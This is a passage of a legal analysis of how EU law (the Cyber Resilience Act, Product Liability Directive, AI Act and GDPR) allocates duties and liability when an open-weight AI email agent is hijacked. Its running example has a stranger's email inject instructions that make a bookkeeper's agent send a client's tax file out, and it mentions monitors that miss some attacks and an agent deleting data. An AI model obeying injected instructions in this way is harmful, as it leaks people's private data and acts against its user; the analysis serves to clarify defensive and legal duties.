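It is unclear how much support counts as "systematic". The Cybersecurity Coalition complains in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) that the Commission did not exempt organisations that give only incidental support. A company that occasionally lends a programmer to B's project has a good argument that its support is not systematic, but the Commission's guidance doesn't confirm this.

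### Are weights software?

All of this assumes that weights are software, which is doubtful. Under the CRA's definition, software must consist of "computer code". The March draft explains computer code as instructions that are either written in a programming language or directly executable by a processor. Weights are numbers that a program such as Ollama uses in its calculations, much as a spreadsheet program uses the figures in a spreadsheet. The draft's chapters on scope and open source do not mention AI models.

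On a literal reading, then, weights are data. The argument for calling them software is that an agent's choices come mostly from them. Nobody writes explicit rules for when the bookkeeper's agent should open a tax file or send an email, and a tendency to obey strangers is the sort of exploitable weakness that the CRA is meant to reduce. A weaker argument is that Ollama interprets weights, since the draft says it makes no difference whether code is compiled or interpreted. The comparison is loose because Ollama's own code determines which calculations to run and the weights only supply the values.

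Most releases contain more than weights. Many include a template, a short piece of code that puts the conversation into the format the model was trained on. The template is software in the ordinary sense, but it would be odd if A's duties for a model worth millions depended on a few dozen lines of code.

Calling the weights a component neither exempts A from the CRA nor brings A under it, because Article 3(6) limits components to software and hardware, and whether weights are software is still in doubt. That doubt does not help C, because C's installer is software either way, and C has to consider the security of the whole product, including a model that is easy to hijack.

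The PLD is broader, and its recital 13 lists AI systems as an example of software. A model alone is probably not an AI system, since the EU's AI Act treats models as parts of systems that also need other parts, such as a user interface. But the PLD defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that someone integrates into a product or connects with it. Weights inside C's installer fit that definition even if they are not software.

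Recital 13 could be an obstacle, because it also says that information is not a product and gives e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. A footnote in the March draft says that computer code itself is not a product under the PLD, so manufacturers who supply code can't be liable under it. That is too broad if it means code in any form, because the PLD expressly makes software a product. The draft also states that it doesn't apply to other EU laws. In any case, weights seem different from an e-book, because the bookkeeper's computer uses them to choose an action and the scaffold carries it out, whereas a person who reads an e-book decides what to do.

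### Are open-weight models open source?

If weights are software, the FOSS rules apply only if A openly shares the weights' "source code". Source code normally means the text that programmers write and edit, and a model has no exact equivalent. The closest candidates are the training code and data, which many releasers keep private, and the weights themselves.

The European Commission's draft says users need source code because without it they can't practically modify or meaningfully reuse software. If the purpose of source code is to let others make changes, a model's weights serve it fairly well, because people routinely modify open-weight models by training them further, without access to the original data.

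Weights alone are poorly suited to studying a model, and Recital 14 of the EU's Product Liability Directive lists study among the freedoms that free and open-source licences give. An outsider who has only the weights can test whether a model obeys a malicious email, but can't look up what in its training made it do so. The Open Source Initiative's *Openly Shared* says that legislators added the words "openly shared" to the Cyber Resilience Act on purpose, and that the Act's definition goes beyond the Initiative's own definition of open source. Since 2024, the Initiative's definition of open-source AI has required the weights, the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, which most open-weight models don't provide.

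The final guidance is more flexible than the draft about where and how developers share code. The Cybersecurity Coalition had worried that the draft was too narrow, and the Commission clarified that common ways of sharing code upstream (with the original project) or downstream (with later users) can qualify. But this clarification does not help identify a model's source code.

Weights without training code are probably not FOSS in the ordinary meaning of the words, since A produced them by running other code on data. But a court would only reach this question if it had already interpreted "computer code" more broadly than usual to include weights. It would then have some reason to interpret "source code" in the same way.

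A model's licence may rule out FOSS status even if its source code does not. Of the small models that proved easy to hijack in the tests on compliance documents, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Llama-3.1-8B uses Meta's own licence, which bans certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. Article 3(48) requires the licence to grant "all rights" to make the software freely usable. The March draft lists no acceptable licences and refers to use without "undue restriction", so a ban on building weapons, for example, might be allowed. The user limit is harder to defend because it means that some companies can't use the model freely, even though it will never affect a bookkeeper.

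A model that fails the FOSS test is not automatically a commercial product. A student who publishes an experimental model for non-commercial use, for example, is not engaged in a commercial activity. Failing the test matters more for a company, which would then have to rely on the general test, under which free supply counts as commercial whenever it takes place in a business-related context. It would be hard to argue that a free model released under a company's brand, as part of its strategy, falls outside such a context.

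The AI Act has a test designed for models. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* reports that models released under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from some duties if they meet transparency conditions. Under Article 53(2), the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the training data. The exemption covers certain documentation duties and isn't available for models the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Recital 103 also denies it to providers who monetise their models, and gives examples of monetisation similar to the CRA's.

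A model can therefore be open under the AI Act without being FOSS under the CRA or PLD. The EU adopted all three laws in 2024, and only the AI Act mentions weights in its test for openness. Legislators may have known how to include weights and chosen not to in the other two, but it seems at least as likely that the people drafting rules for software didn't have models in mind.

### Giving away weights and selling access

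Many of those who release model weights are businesses. DeepSeek, for example, publishes weights and also charges customers to use its models on its servers. Suppose A does the same with the model the bookkeeper downloaded. The CRA's text supports three interpretations of A's role.

**A is a manufacturer.** Under Article 3(13), a manufacturer develops a product and markets it under its own name "for payment, monetisation or free of charge". Recital 15 treats an intention to monetise as a sign of commercial activity, and a free release can attract developers who later pay for the hosted version. Orrick reports that free and open-source software can be on the market without direct payments if it is used to monetise other products or services.

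But recital 15's example is a platform "through which" the manufacturer sells other services. Users of the free VPN app can buy more servers inside it, whereas the bookkeeper can't buy anything through A's weights and may never visit A's website again. If every free release that improved a company's reputation counted as monetisation, hardly any company could publish FOSS outside the market, and the rules on community versions would make little sense. The argument that A monetises the weights is stronger if A's package promotes the paid service or if its licence makes some businesses pay to use the weights.

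**A is a steward.** The closest comparison is the community version. If selling an almost identical program doesn't make the free copy commercial, selling access to a model on a server shouldn't make its free weights commercial either. Also, under the March draft, a company that develops a FOSS component for its own paid products and publishes it for free is the component's steward, not its manufacturer. A similarly uses its weights in a paid service and publishes them for others to build on.

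There is a small mismatch, because the hosted model is not a paid *product* under the CRA. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, for software to count as a product, the user has to obtain it and run it on their own side. This strengthens A's position, because A then sells no version that the CRA would treat as a product.

The requirement of sustained support is a bigger problem. The draft seems to make a company the steward of its community version automatically, but under another paragraph, a company that publishes free components is a steward only if it supports them on a sustained basis. Article 3(14) supports the stricter reading. Some developers who release weights keep fixing and improving a model family, but others upload a file and start on the next model, which is hard to describe as systematic support for the development of the old one.

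**A is neither a manufacturer nor a steward.** This is the case if weights are not software, because the CRA then does not apply. It is also the case if the weights are FOSS and A neither monetises them nor gives them sustained support. The draft expressly accepts that a legal person may publish FOSS without taking on either role.

With a licence such as Apache 2.0, the manufacturer reading looks like the weakest of the three, provided that weights can be FOSS. Whether A is a steward or neither would then depend on its continued support. With a restrictive licence, the manufacturer reading becomes much stronger, because the FOSS rules no longer apply and A can't be a steward. A's best defence would then be that weights are not software. Awkwardly, a company that shares its weights on restrictive terms would therefore have either all of a manufacturer's duties or none, depending on whether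 a court treats weights as software.

The PLD has no steward role, so it either covers A's release or doesn't. The hosted version is a product under the PLD, but the bookkeeper didn't use it. Article 2(2) excludes FOSS that is developed *or* supplied outside a commercial activity. This suggests that non-commercial supply is enough to exclude the downloaded weights, even if, as an injured client could argue, A developed the model as part of a business. If A asks for neither money nor personal data and the weights count as FOSS, the client has a weak claim against A under the PLD. If the weights don't count as FOSS, A's commercial motives for the release become relevant again.

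### Sites that host models

People usually download weights from sites such as Hugging Face, which host models from thousands of publishers, so the bookkeeper probably didn't get them from A's own website. Under the CRA, a company that passes on a product unchanged in the course of a commercial activity is a distributor. Merely hosting products on an open repository doesn't make them available on the market (Recital 20), so a hosting site becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software commercially itself.

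The European Commission concludes in a draft example that a public package repository has no duties when a developer publishes a free library there. That library was never a commercial product, so the example doesn't cover a site that hosts a model whose publisher is a manufacturer. Recital 20 still protects such a site if it is passive. It offers less protection to a site that selects models, converts them into smaller versions for home computers and promotes them under its own name to attract customers for a paid service. That site may itself be a manufacturer, because it supplies its own variant.

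Recital 14 of the PLD also protects open repositories, unless the supply is commercial. Under Article 8(4), an online platform where consumers can make contracts with traders at a distance can be liable like a distributor, but only under two conditions. First, the way it presents the product must lead an average consumer to believe that the platform, or someone under its control, provides it. Second, the platform must fail to name a responsible company, such as the manufacturer or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

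A typical model-hosting site would rarely meet both conditions. Clicking "accept" on a free licence may not be the kind of contract the rule covers, and a model's page usually shows the publisher's name at the top. Even if a consumer thought the model came from the site, the site could normally avoid liability by identifying the publisher, as long as that publisher is a company the PLD covers. If an anonymous account uploaded the weights, the site may have no such publisher to name, but it could argue that the upload was never a commercial supply.

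## The security duties that follow from each role

If C sells its installer in the EU, C is a manufacturer under the CRA and has far more duties than A, B or the bookkeeper. Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027, but the duty to report certain flaws and attacks to the authorities has applied since 11 September 2026. According to SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a guide from a security consultancy, the reporting duty also covers products already on the market. It therefore applies to an installer C sells today.

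### What a manufacturer has to do

C has to start with a written risk assessment. Under Article 13, as reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, the assessment must consider the product's intended purpose, how people can be expected to use it, the environment it runs in and the assets it should protect. In the bookkeeper's case, the environment includes a mailbox that anyone can write to, and the assets include a folder of clients' tax files. C therefore has to consider text the agent reads from other people as well as what its owner types.

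The assessment shows how C should meet the "essential requirements" in Annex I. Part I of cyberresilienceact.eu's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* begins with a general duty to ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". It then sets more specific requirements, several of which match the measures that work against hijacks. The product must have secure default settings, keep data confidential, offer attackers few ways in, limit the damage when an attack succeeds, and record security-relevant activity. If C copied OpenClaw's defaults, with the sandbox off and commands running without approval, it would struggle to call them secure. Part II covers flaws found later. C must list the product's software components, test the product regularly, fix flaws without delay, and supply security updates for free.

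This work continues for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. A may abandon the model during that period, and C would then have to replace it or protect it in some other way. Article 13(10) lets a manufacturer fix only the latest version of its software, provided users can upgrade for free and without paying to adapt their systems. SCHUTZWERK notes that new hardware is such a cost. If a more resistant model needs a bigger graphics card than the bookkeeper owns, C can't simply tell the bookkeeper to upgrade.

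Before selling the installer, C must also document all this, declare that the product complies and put the CE mark on it. Manufacturers of certain "important" products face stricter checks, sometimes by an outside body. The closest category of important product is virtual assistants for smart homes, so C can probably assess its own product.

The CRA's official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets the maximum fine for breaching the essential requirements or a manufacturer's main duties at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 71 brings the reporting duty forward to 2026 but not the article on fines, so on a literal reading authorities can't impose the CRA's fines until December 2027.

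A would have the same duties if a court treated its weights as a commercial product. These would include providing fixes for five years, which would be awkward for a company that has already moved on to its next model.

### What stewards and end users have to do

If B is an open-source steward, Article 24 requires B to have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws. B must also cooperate with the authorities when they ask. It has to report exploited flaws only to the extent that it is involved in developing the software, and severe incidents only if they affect the systems it provides for that development. B needs no risk assessment, CE mark or five-year support period. Authorities can order a steward to correct a breach of Article 24, but they can't fine it.

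So B, who writes the code that could stop a hijacked model, has much lighter security duties than C, who may only have packaged that code. The CRA addresses this by requiring C to check the components it uses. Because B's code is open, C can also change it and switch the sandbox on before shipping. This division of labour is reasonable as long as someone fills C's role.

The CRA has no comparable duties for end users. Under Article 6, a product has to meet the essential requirements on the assumption that people install and maintain it properly and apply the necessary security updates. If the bookkeeper ignores updates for a year, C is not in breach because of a flaw it has already fixed, and the CRA doesn't penalise the bookkeeper either. (Data protection law is less forgiving.)

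If the bookkeeper downloads A's weights and B's scaffold and connects them without C's help, nobody has a manufacturer's duty to assess the combination, even though the combination makes the leak possible. B is at most a steward, A may have no duties, and the bookkeeper is a user.

### Whether the CRA bans agents that can be hijacked

Annex I says that products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Taken alone, that requirement could rule out email agents altogether, because prompt injection is widely known and has no complete fix. Article 3(40) defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and a model that may obey a stranger's email is plainly susceptible. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". Under the European Commission's March draft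 guidance, a manufacturer knows of such a vulnerability if a prominent public database lists it or the manufacturer's own tests reveal it. Prominent reports in reliable media can also be enough.

C could answer that a weakness of language models in general is not necessarily an exploitable vulnerability in C's product. Under the draft, a reported flaw may not be exploitable in a particular product, which partly supports this answer. If C's agent can send files only to people the bookkeeper has approved, the hidden instruction may fool the model and still achieve nothing. C's argument is good if the agent has strong checks outside the model, but poor if its only protection is that the model usually resists, especially if the model is small.

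C's better argument is that the requirement depends on risk. Annex I applies it "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". Under the draft, the manufacturer decides whether the product is secure enough to sell or needs a fix first, considering how serious the flaw is and how easily attackers can use it. The Commission also accepts in the draft that nobody can eliminate cybersecurity risk entirely. So the lack of a complete fix for injection is not enough to keep every agent off the market.

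But C must still reduce the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after its security measures, to a level that meets the essential requirements. According to SCHUTZWERK, the final guidance does not let a manufacturer justify residual risk merely by citing cost, commercial strategy or its own tolerance for risk. In the draft, the Commission says that user information cannot make up for shortcomings in a product's design, so a notice telling the bookkeeper to "proceed at your own risk" would not help C much.

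A manufacturer can sometimes limit a product to trusted environments, if that restriction is realistic. In SCHUTZWERK's example, a note saying "operate in trusted networks only" doesn't replace a login on a control system's interface. The restriction makes even less sense for an email agent, because anyone can write to the bookkeeper's mailbox, and dealing with those messages is what C is selling.

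If security measures don't reduce the risk enough, C may have to make the agent do less. Orrick reports that the final guidance mentions changes to a product's design, functionality or intended purpose. C could, for example, block attachments to new addresses, or let the agent write drafts but not send them. An email agent that can't send email is arguably a different product, but the Commission expressly expects manufacturers to consider changing what the product is for.

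The acceptable level of risk is much less clear. Even the strict monitor that Aljumaily and colleagues tested let some attacks through. A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters, but it looks worse for one with access to tax files, because an attacker can easily send a hundred emails.

Official technical standards could eventually help C. Once the EU has cited a "harmonised standard" in its Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. As of 27 July 2026, the EU had not cited any for the CRA, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so C would have to defend its own judgement without one.

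On the most convincing reading, C may sell an agent whose model can be fooled, but not if the agent gives that model wide permissions and relies on it not to misuse them. No court has decided the question, so courts could still adopt a stricter or more lenient reading.

Ordinary bugs are simpler. The flaw in OpenClaw's settings guard, for example, is listed in a public database, and B can patch it. C would struggle to justify first putting an installer with the affected version on the market in 2028.

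### How far C answers for A's and B's work

Article 13(5) requires C to use due diligence so that third-party components don't compromise its product. The duty covers FOSS that nobody supplies commercially. Recital 34 suggests checking whether a component has a CE mark, whether it gets regular security updates and whether public databases list flaws in it. C could also run further security tests.

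Those tests matter most for a model. Free weights will rarely have a CE mark, and a vulnerability database is a good place to find bugs in B's scaffold but a poor guide to how easily A's model obeys strangers. Under the March draft, C should first work out what its product needs from each component and then verify that the component provides it. If C relies on the model to resist injections, C needs evidence that it does, preferably from attacks that adapt to the model. If C assumes that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, it needs less from the model and more from the monitor. (If weights are not software, Article 13(5) may not cover them, but C's own risk assessment still has to.)

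On a strict view, C is responsible for a component as if C had written it. Addleshaw Goddard's account of the final guidance partly supports this view. By that account, a company that assembles components into a new product under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, even if it bought or adapted the parts. But Orrick reports that manufacturers do not become responsible for a FOSS component's individual compliance.

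These statements are compatible. C doesn't have to do B's paperwork or make the scaffold comply as a separate product, but the finished installer must be secure. The two views give different results for a hidden flaw. If B's volunteers make a programming mistake that reasonable checks wouldn't reveal, C has probably met its duty until it learns of the mistake, but C might already be in breach if its own programmers had made the mistake through careless design. The difference doesn't help C much with prompt injection, because people in the business know that models are susceptible to it.

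Article 13(6) also requires C to report any vulnerability it finds in a component to whoever makes or maintains that component, and to share the code or documentation for any fix C has developed. Addleshaw Goddard notes that C needn't report a flaw that the maintainer already knows about, or one in a component that no longer has a maintainer. Under the March draft, C also needn't report a flaw that arises only from the way C combined components.

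C doesn't have to tell A that language models can be hijacked, because A already knows. But if C finds a setting that the scaffold should protect but doesn't, C must tell B. If C has patched B's code, C must offer B the patch, which B is free to reject.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, for example on accounting records. Under Article 3(30), a change to a product already on the market is a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the security requirements in Part I of Annex I or if it changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. A substantially modified product counts as new, and whoever modified and supplied it counts as its manufacturer.

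If C fine-tunes A's model before putting it into the installer, C is building a new product from an adapted component, so C is its manufacturer and is responsible for all of it even without this rule. The rule matters when C retrains the model in an installer already on sale, or when another company retrains it and sells the result. It can also bring products from before December 2027 under the full CRA.

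In the draft, the Commission asks whether a change adds new ways to attack the product, makes an existing attack more likely to succeed or makes its consequences worse, regardless of how much training the change involved. Suppose C retrains the model to recognise VAT codes and the training happens to weaken its resistance to injection. The agent's purpose hasn't changed, but attacks on it are now more likely to succeed, so the modification is probably substantial unless C's original risk assessment covered that possibility. C can only find out whether resistance has weakened by testing the model before and after training, even if the new training data contain only invoices.

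Training a model specifically to resist injection would normally count as a security update, which is generally not a substantial modification. Addleshaw Goddard points to an exception for updates that introduce new risks or change the product's purpose beyond what the manufacturer foresaw.

Adding agent functions is a clearer case than retraining. The Commission's draft examples of substantial modification include an update to an app that displays and organises emails and other personal data. The update lets the app profile users and make decisions about their content without their intervention. An email program that starts sending replies by itself would be at least as big a change. Recital 39, reproduced in Springlex (2024), gives a smaller example, a new input element that requires the manufacturer to check the input. Connecting C's agent to a new chat service could fall under it, since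 strangers would have another way to reach the model.

C can plan for later changes in its original risk assessment. If that assessment covers a later function and its safeguards, switching the function on is not a substantial modification under the draft. The assessment could also cover regular retraining, provided that C sets limits on how far resistance may fall and checks them each time it retrains.

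If another company modifies C's product, that company's duties cover only the part it modified, unless the change affects the security of the whole product. This limit probably won't help a company that modifies an agent's model, because the model chooses nearly everything the agent does. A bookkeeper who fine-tunes a model only for use in the office still has no manufacturer's duties.

### When someone has to report a hijack

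Suppose the bookkeeper notices the strange email in the sent folder and calls C. Under Article 14, C must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the product's security. C files one report through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and it goes to both ENISA and a national response team.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
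|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The clock starts when C becomes aware, meaning that after a prompt first assessment it is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product. This may be later than the bookkeeper's phone call. If the bookkeeper calls on Monday and C reproduces the attack from the agent's log on Tuesday morning, the early warning is due by Wednesday morning. C should write down when it became reasonably certain, because cyberresilienceact.eu reports that ENISA's platform doesn't record the moment of awareness.

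A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The bookkeeper permitted the agent to send emails, but not at a stranger's direction, so the hijack meets this definition. Good-faith testing by researchers doesn't, because the CRA's recitals exclude it from mandatory reporting. C would therefore not have had to report successful attacks like those in *Agents of Chaos*, where the researchers attacked their own agents.

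It is harder to say which vulnerability C is reporting. If every hijack exploits one general weakness of language models, C could report it once and never again. C might even avoid the first report, because Addleshaw Goddard says manufacturers needn't report a vulnerability if they already knew before 11 September 2026 that attackers were exploiting it. If each workable attack route through the product is a separate vulnerability, C has to report new routes as attackers use them. The second reading makes more sense, because a response team can warn people about an unsafe email tool or a missing check on attachments but can't do much with a report that language models in general can be hijacked.

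The hijack of one customer's agent fits better under exploited vulnerabilities than under severe incidents. Article 14(5) does, on its face, include it, because it covers incidents that harm a product's ability to protect sensitive data. But the recitals describe severe incidents as attacks on the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance, such as malicious code in its update channel. SCHUTZWERK also relays an example from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, in which a ransomware attack on a customer isn't automatically a severe incident if it can't affect the product's security. An attacker who got into C's update server and changed every customer's agent would clearly cause a severe incident.

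C must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. This may be the most useful part of the duty, because the same email could work on every bookkeeper who bought the installer. The duty to report continues after the support period ends. Authorities can't fine small firms for missing the 24-hour deadline.

If the vulnerability is in A's model or B's scaffold, C must report it to the authorities only if someone has exploited it in C's own product. B must also report it if B is a steward, is involved in developing the affected software and knows of the attack. The bookkeeper has no duty to report under the CRA but may do so voluntarily, and the response team must then tell the manufacturer. Data protection law separately governs notices of personal-data breaches.

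All of this depends on somebody noticing the hijack, and Article 14 doesn't require C to monitor its customers' computers. If the bookkeeper never checks the sent folder, nobody has to report the hijack.

### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds few security duties for an ordinary bookkeeping agent, because its main security rule, Article 15, applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. Article 15 mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which describes prompt injection well.

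The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that legislators have postponed them to fixed dates in late 2027 or 2028. If C later sells a version of its agent for screening job applicants, Article 12 of the CRA prevents some duplicate work. A high-risk product that meets the CRA's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as long as its declaration of conformity shows the required level of protection.

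Article 25(4) could matter more to A. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models, are not. At least on the literal wording, B could therefore ignore C's request for an agreement, but A could not. This requirement seems hard to apply to weights that thousands of strangers download without contacting A.

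The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and don't depend on whether anyone uses the model in a high-risk system. Providers must normally tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do. The open-source exemption in Article 53(2) removes this duty. C may therefore learn less from the maker of an open model than from the maker of a closed one, even though C needs the information more when no hosting company filters the model's input.

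The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk", which rules out the exemption. Article 55 requires the providers of such models to test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models themselves. Models small enough to run on an ordinary home computer are usually far below the threshold. For a large open-weight model, the required tests could uncover a weakness to injection, but they are meant to find risks on the scale of the whole EU market, which are far larger than the loss of one bookkeeper's tax file.

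## Whether a data leak is damage that someone must compensate

Fines under the CRA go to the authorities, so a client whose tax file has leaked needs a separate right to compensation. The PLD imposes strict liability, but only for certain kinds of damage, and a leak isn't one of them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does allow compensation for leaks, but usually only from whoever ran the agent.

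### Damage under the PLD

Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the adopted text of the PLD, limits compensation to "only the following types of damage":

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that someone uses exclusively for work
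- destruction or corruption of data that have no professional use

The PLD treats the destruction of data as "distinct from data leaks" (recital 20). Privacy infringements and pure economic loss (financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury or property damage) should not trigger liability "by themselves" (recital 24). The hijack left the client's tax file intact on the bookkeeper's disk and gave the attacker a copy. So the client can't claim under the PLD for the leak itself, however defective C's installer may be.

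The words "by themselves" allow some claims, because a leak can lead to harm that is on the list. If the client develops an anxiety disorder that a doctor certifies, that is a personal injury. Recital 21 requires an effect on the victim's general state of health that could call for treatment, so ordinary worry is not enough. A client with such a disorder could claim for therapy and lost income, since Article 6(2) covers all material losses that result from a listed type of damage. The client couldn't claim for money that a fraudster obtained with the tax file, because that loss results from the leak and not from the illness.

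A hijacked agent can also do more than send files. The table applies only if the PLD covers the product and the victim can prove a defect and its link to the damage, which are separate requirements.

| Consequence of the hijack | Covered by the PLD? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger receives the client's tax file | No | A leak is not a listed type of damage |
| A fraudster borrows money in the client's name | No | Pure economic loss |
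| The client develops a certified psychological illness | Yes | Personal injury |
| The agent deletes the bookkeeper's family photos | Yes, though a free backup may leave no loss to claim | Private data |
| The agent deletes the clients' tax files | Probably not | The bookkeeper uses them for work |
| The agent ruins a laptop used for both work and family | Yes | Only property used exclusively for work is excluded |

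Oddly, the rules cover a laptop used for both home and work but not a spreadsheet with both household and business accounts. Recital 22 excludes data with any professional use, with the stated aim of avoiding an excessive number of lawsuits.

The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) records a case in which OpenClaw deleted emails and hard-drive data. The cause was a malfunction, not a hijack, but a hijacker could order the same deletion. C may have to pay if an attacker gets C's agent to delete the bookkeeper's family photos, but under the PLD C owes nothing for the leak if the attacker gets the agent to send the photos to a blackmailer, even if the flaw is identical.

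### The GDPR's security duty

Article 2(4) of the PLD does not affect data protection law. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage from an infringement of the regulation can claim compensation from a controller or a processor. A controller decides why and how personal data are processed, and a processor processes them on the controller's behalf. The damage can be material, such as money lost to fraud, or non-material, such as distress.

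A leak is not automatically an infringement. To prove one, the client would usually rely on Article 32, which requires security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the kind of processing.

The leading case on attacks by outsiders is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), C-340/21. In July 2019 the media revealed that attackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that data on more than 6 million people were online. One of them, VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might misuse her data, blackmail her or even kidnap her. The agency answered that it was itself the victim of a crime.

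The Court decided that a successful attack does not in itself prove that the security was inadequate, since the GDPR requires controllers to manage risk, not eliminate it. But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. It also can't escape liability merely because a criminal caused the leak, and has to prove that it was in no way responsible.

The agent's settings and logs are on the bookkeeper's computer, so it helps the client a great deal not to have to explain how the injection worked. The bookkeeper must instead explain why it was reasonable to let an agent that reads strangers' emails open tax files and send attachments.

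A week after the Bulgarian ruling, the Court decided C-667/21, in which an employee of a German medical service objected to how it handled his health data when assessing his fitness for work. The Court confirmed that a controller is liable only if it was at fault, but that the law presumes fault until the controller disproves it. Liability under the GDPR is therefore closer to negligence with a reversed burden of proof than to the PLD's strict liability.

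The bookkeeper would struggle to disprove fault if the agent ran on OpenClaw's default settings. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, says that a configuration in which an agent answers email automatically, accepts messages that may contain attacks, and has unrestricted access to sensitive information "should not be allowed". Its "Rule of 2" permits at most two of the three elements that Willison calls the lethal trifecta, unless a human supervises or some other safeguard applies. In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority also warned against using OpenClaw and similar agents, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan Horse for hackers*. Neither the guidance nor the warning binds a court, but a business would now find it hard to argue that the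 danger was unforeseeable.

A bookkeeper who let the agent write drafts but not send them, or who used a strict monitor, would have a much better defence. The bookkeeper might owe nothing if a rare attack still got through, or if a hidden bug in B's code defeated a sandbox that the bookkeeper had sensibly switched on. The client would then have no claim under either law, even though the data had leaked.

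The bookkeeper also has to report the leak. Article 33 requires a controller to notify the data protection authority of a breach, within 72 hours of learning of it where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high, which it probably is when a stranger has someone's tax file. C has a separate duty to report under the CRA, so both may have to file reports after one hijack, to different authorities and with different deadlines. The details may change, as the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out a proposal to amend the GDPR.

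### What the client can claim for

If a fraudster uses the tax file, the client can claim the lost money as material damage. It is harder to say what the client can claim if nothing further happens.

The Court began to answer this question in May 2023, in C-300/21. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings. One man, upset at the party it linked him to, sought €1,000 in compensation. The Court held that claimants must have suffered damage, not just an infringement, but that national courts can't require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness. In the Bulgarian case, it added that fear of future misuse can be damage if the fear is well founded.

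A purely hypothetical risk is not enough for compensation. In C-687/21, staff at a German electronics shop mistakenly handed a customer's paperwork to someone else and got it back within about half an hour, apparently before anyone had read it. The bookkeeper's client has a stronger case, because the attacker went looking for the file and it is reasonable to expect them to use it.

Lawyers disagree about whether a client who has lost control of the data but isn't particularly afraid has suffered damage. Clyde & Co's *Loss of control over personal data* (2025) argues that the Court treats loss of control only as a possible cause of damage, not as damage in itself. It cites judgments in which the Court says a short loss of control "can cause" or "may cause" damage.

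Germany's Federal Court of Justice takes the opposite view, that loss of control over personal data is itself damage. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) reports that the court reaffirmed this in November 2025, in a case about a music streaming service whose user data appeared on the darknet. Allnutt and Becker (2026), in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU*, explain the court's reasoning. If loss of control only caused damage, there would have to be some intermediate harm between losing control and suffering tangible consequences, and it's hard to say what that would be. The court did not strictly need to decide the point, because someone had already misused the data.

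The Court of Justice of the European Union has since moved closer to the German position. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), a man subscribed to an optician's newsletter, soon asked to see the data the optician held on him, and demanded compensation when it refused. The optician said that he did this systematically to make money. The Court held that non-material damage includes loss of control over personal data, provided that the claimant actually suffered it and that the claimant's own conduct was not its determining cause. Allnutt and Becker read this as recognising loss of control as harm in itself. That seems the better reading, though a defendant can still dispute what "actually suffered" means. The exception for the claimant's conduct shouldn't defeat a claim by the bookkeeper's client, who handed over the file to get a tax return done.

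After a cyberattack on Latvia's road traffic authority, Ineta Ziemele, a judge on the Court, said that all 1.2 million people affected had a right to compensation for moral harm even before anyone misused their data, according to Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026). She said this in a television interview, and it is not a ruling of the Court.

Compensation may be small even when someone has a right to it. National courts set the amount, which is meant to make up for the harm, not to punish. In *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a bank employee had mistakenly sent information about a job applicant to an outsider. Allnutt and Becker report that the Court accepted negative feelings such as fear or annoyance as damage if the applicant proved them, but did not let the bank's degree of fault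 affect the amount. A liable bookkeeper who ignored every warning therefore owes no more for the same harm than one who made a small mistake.

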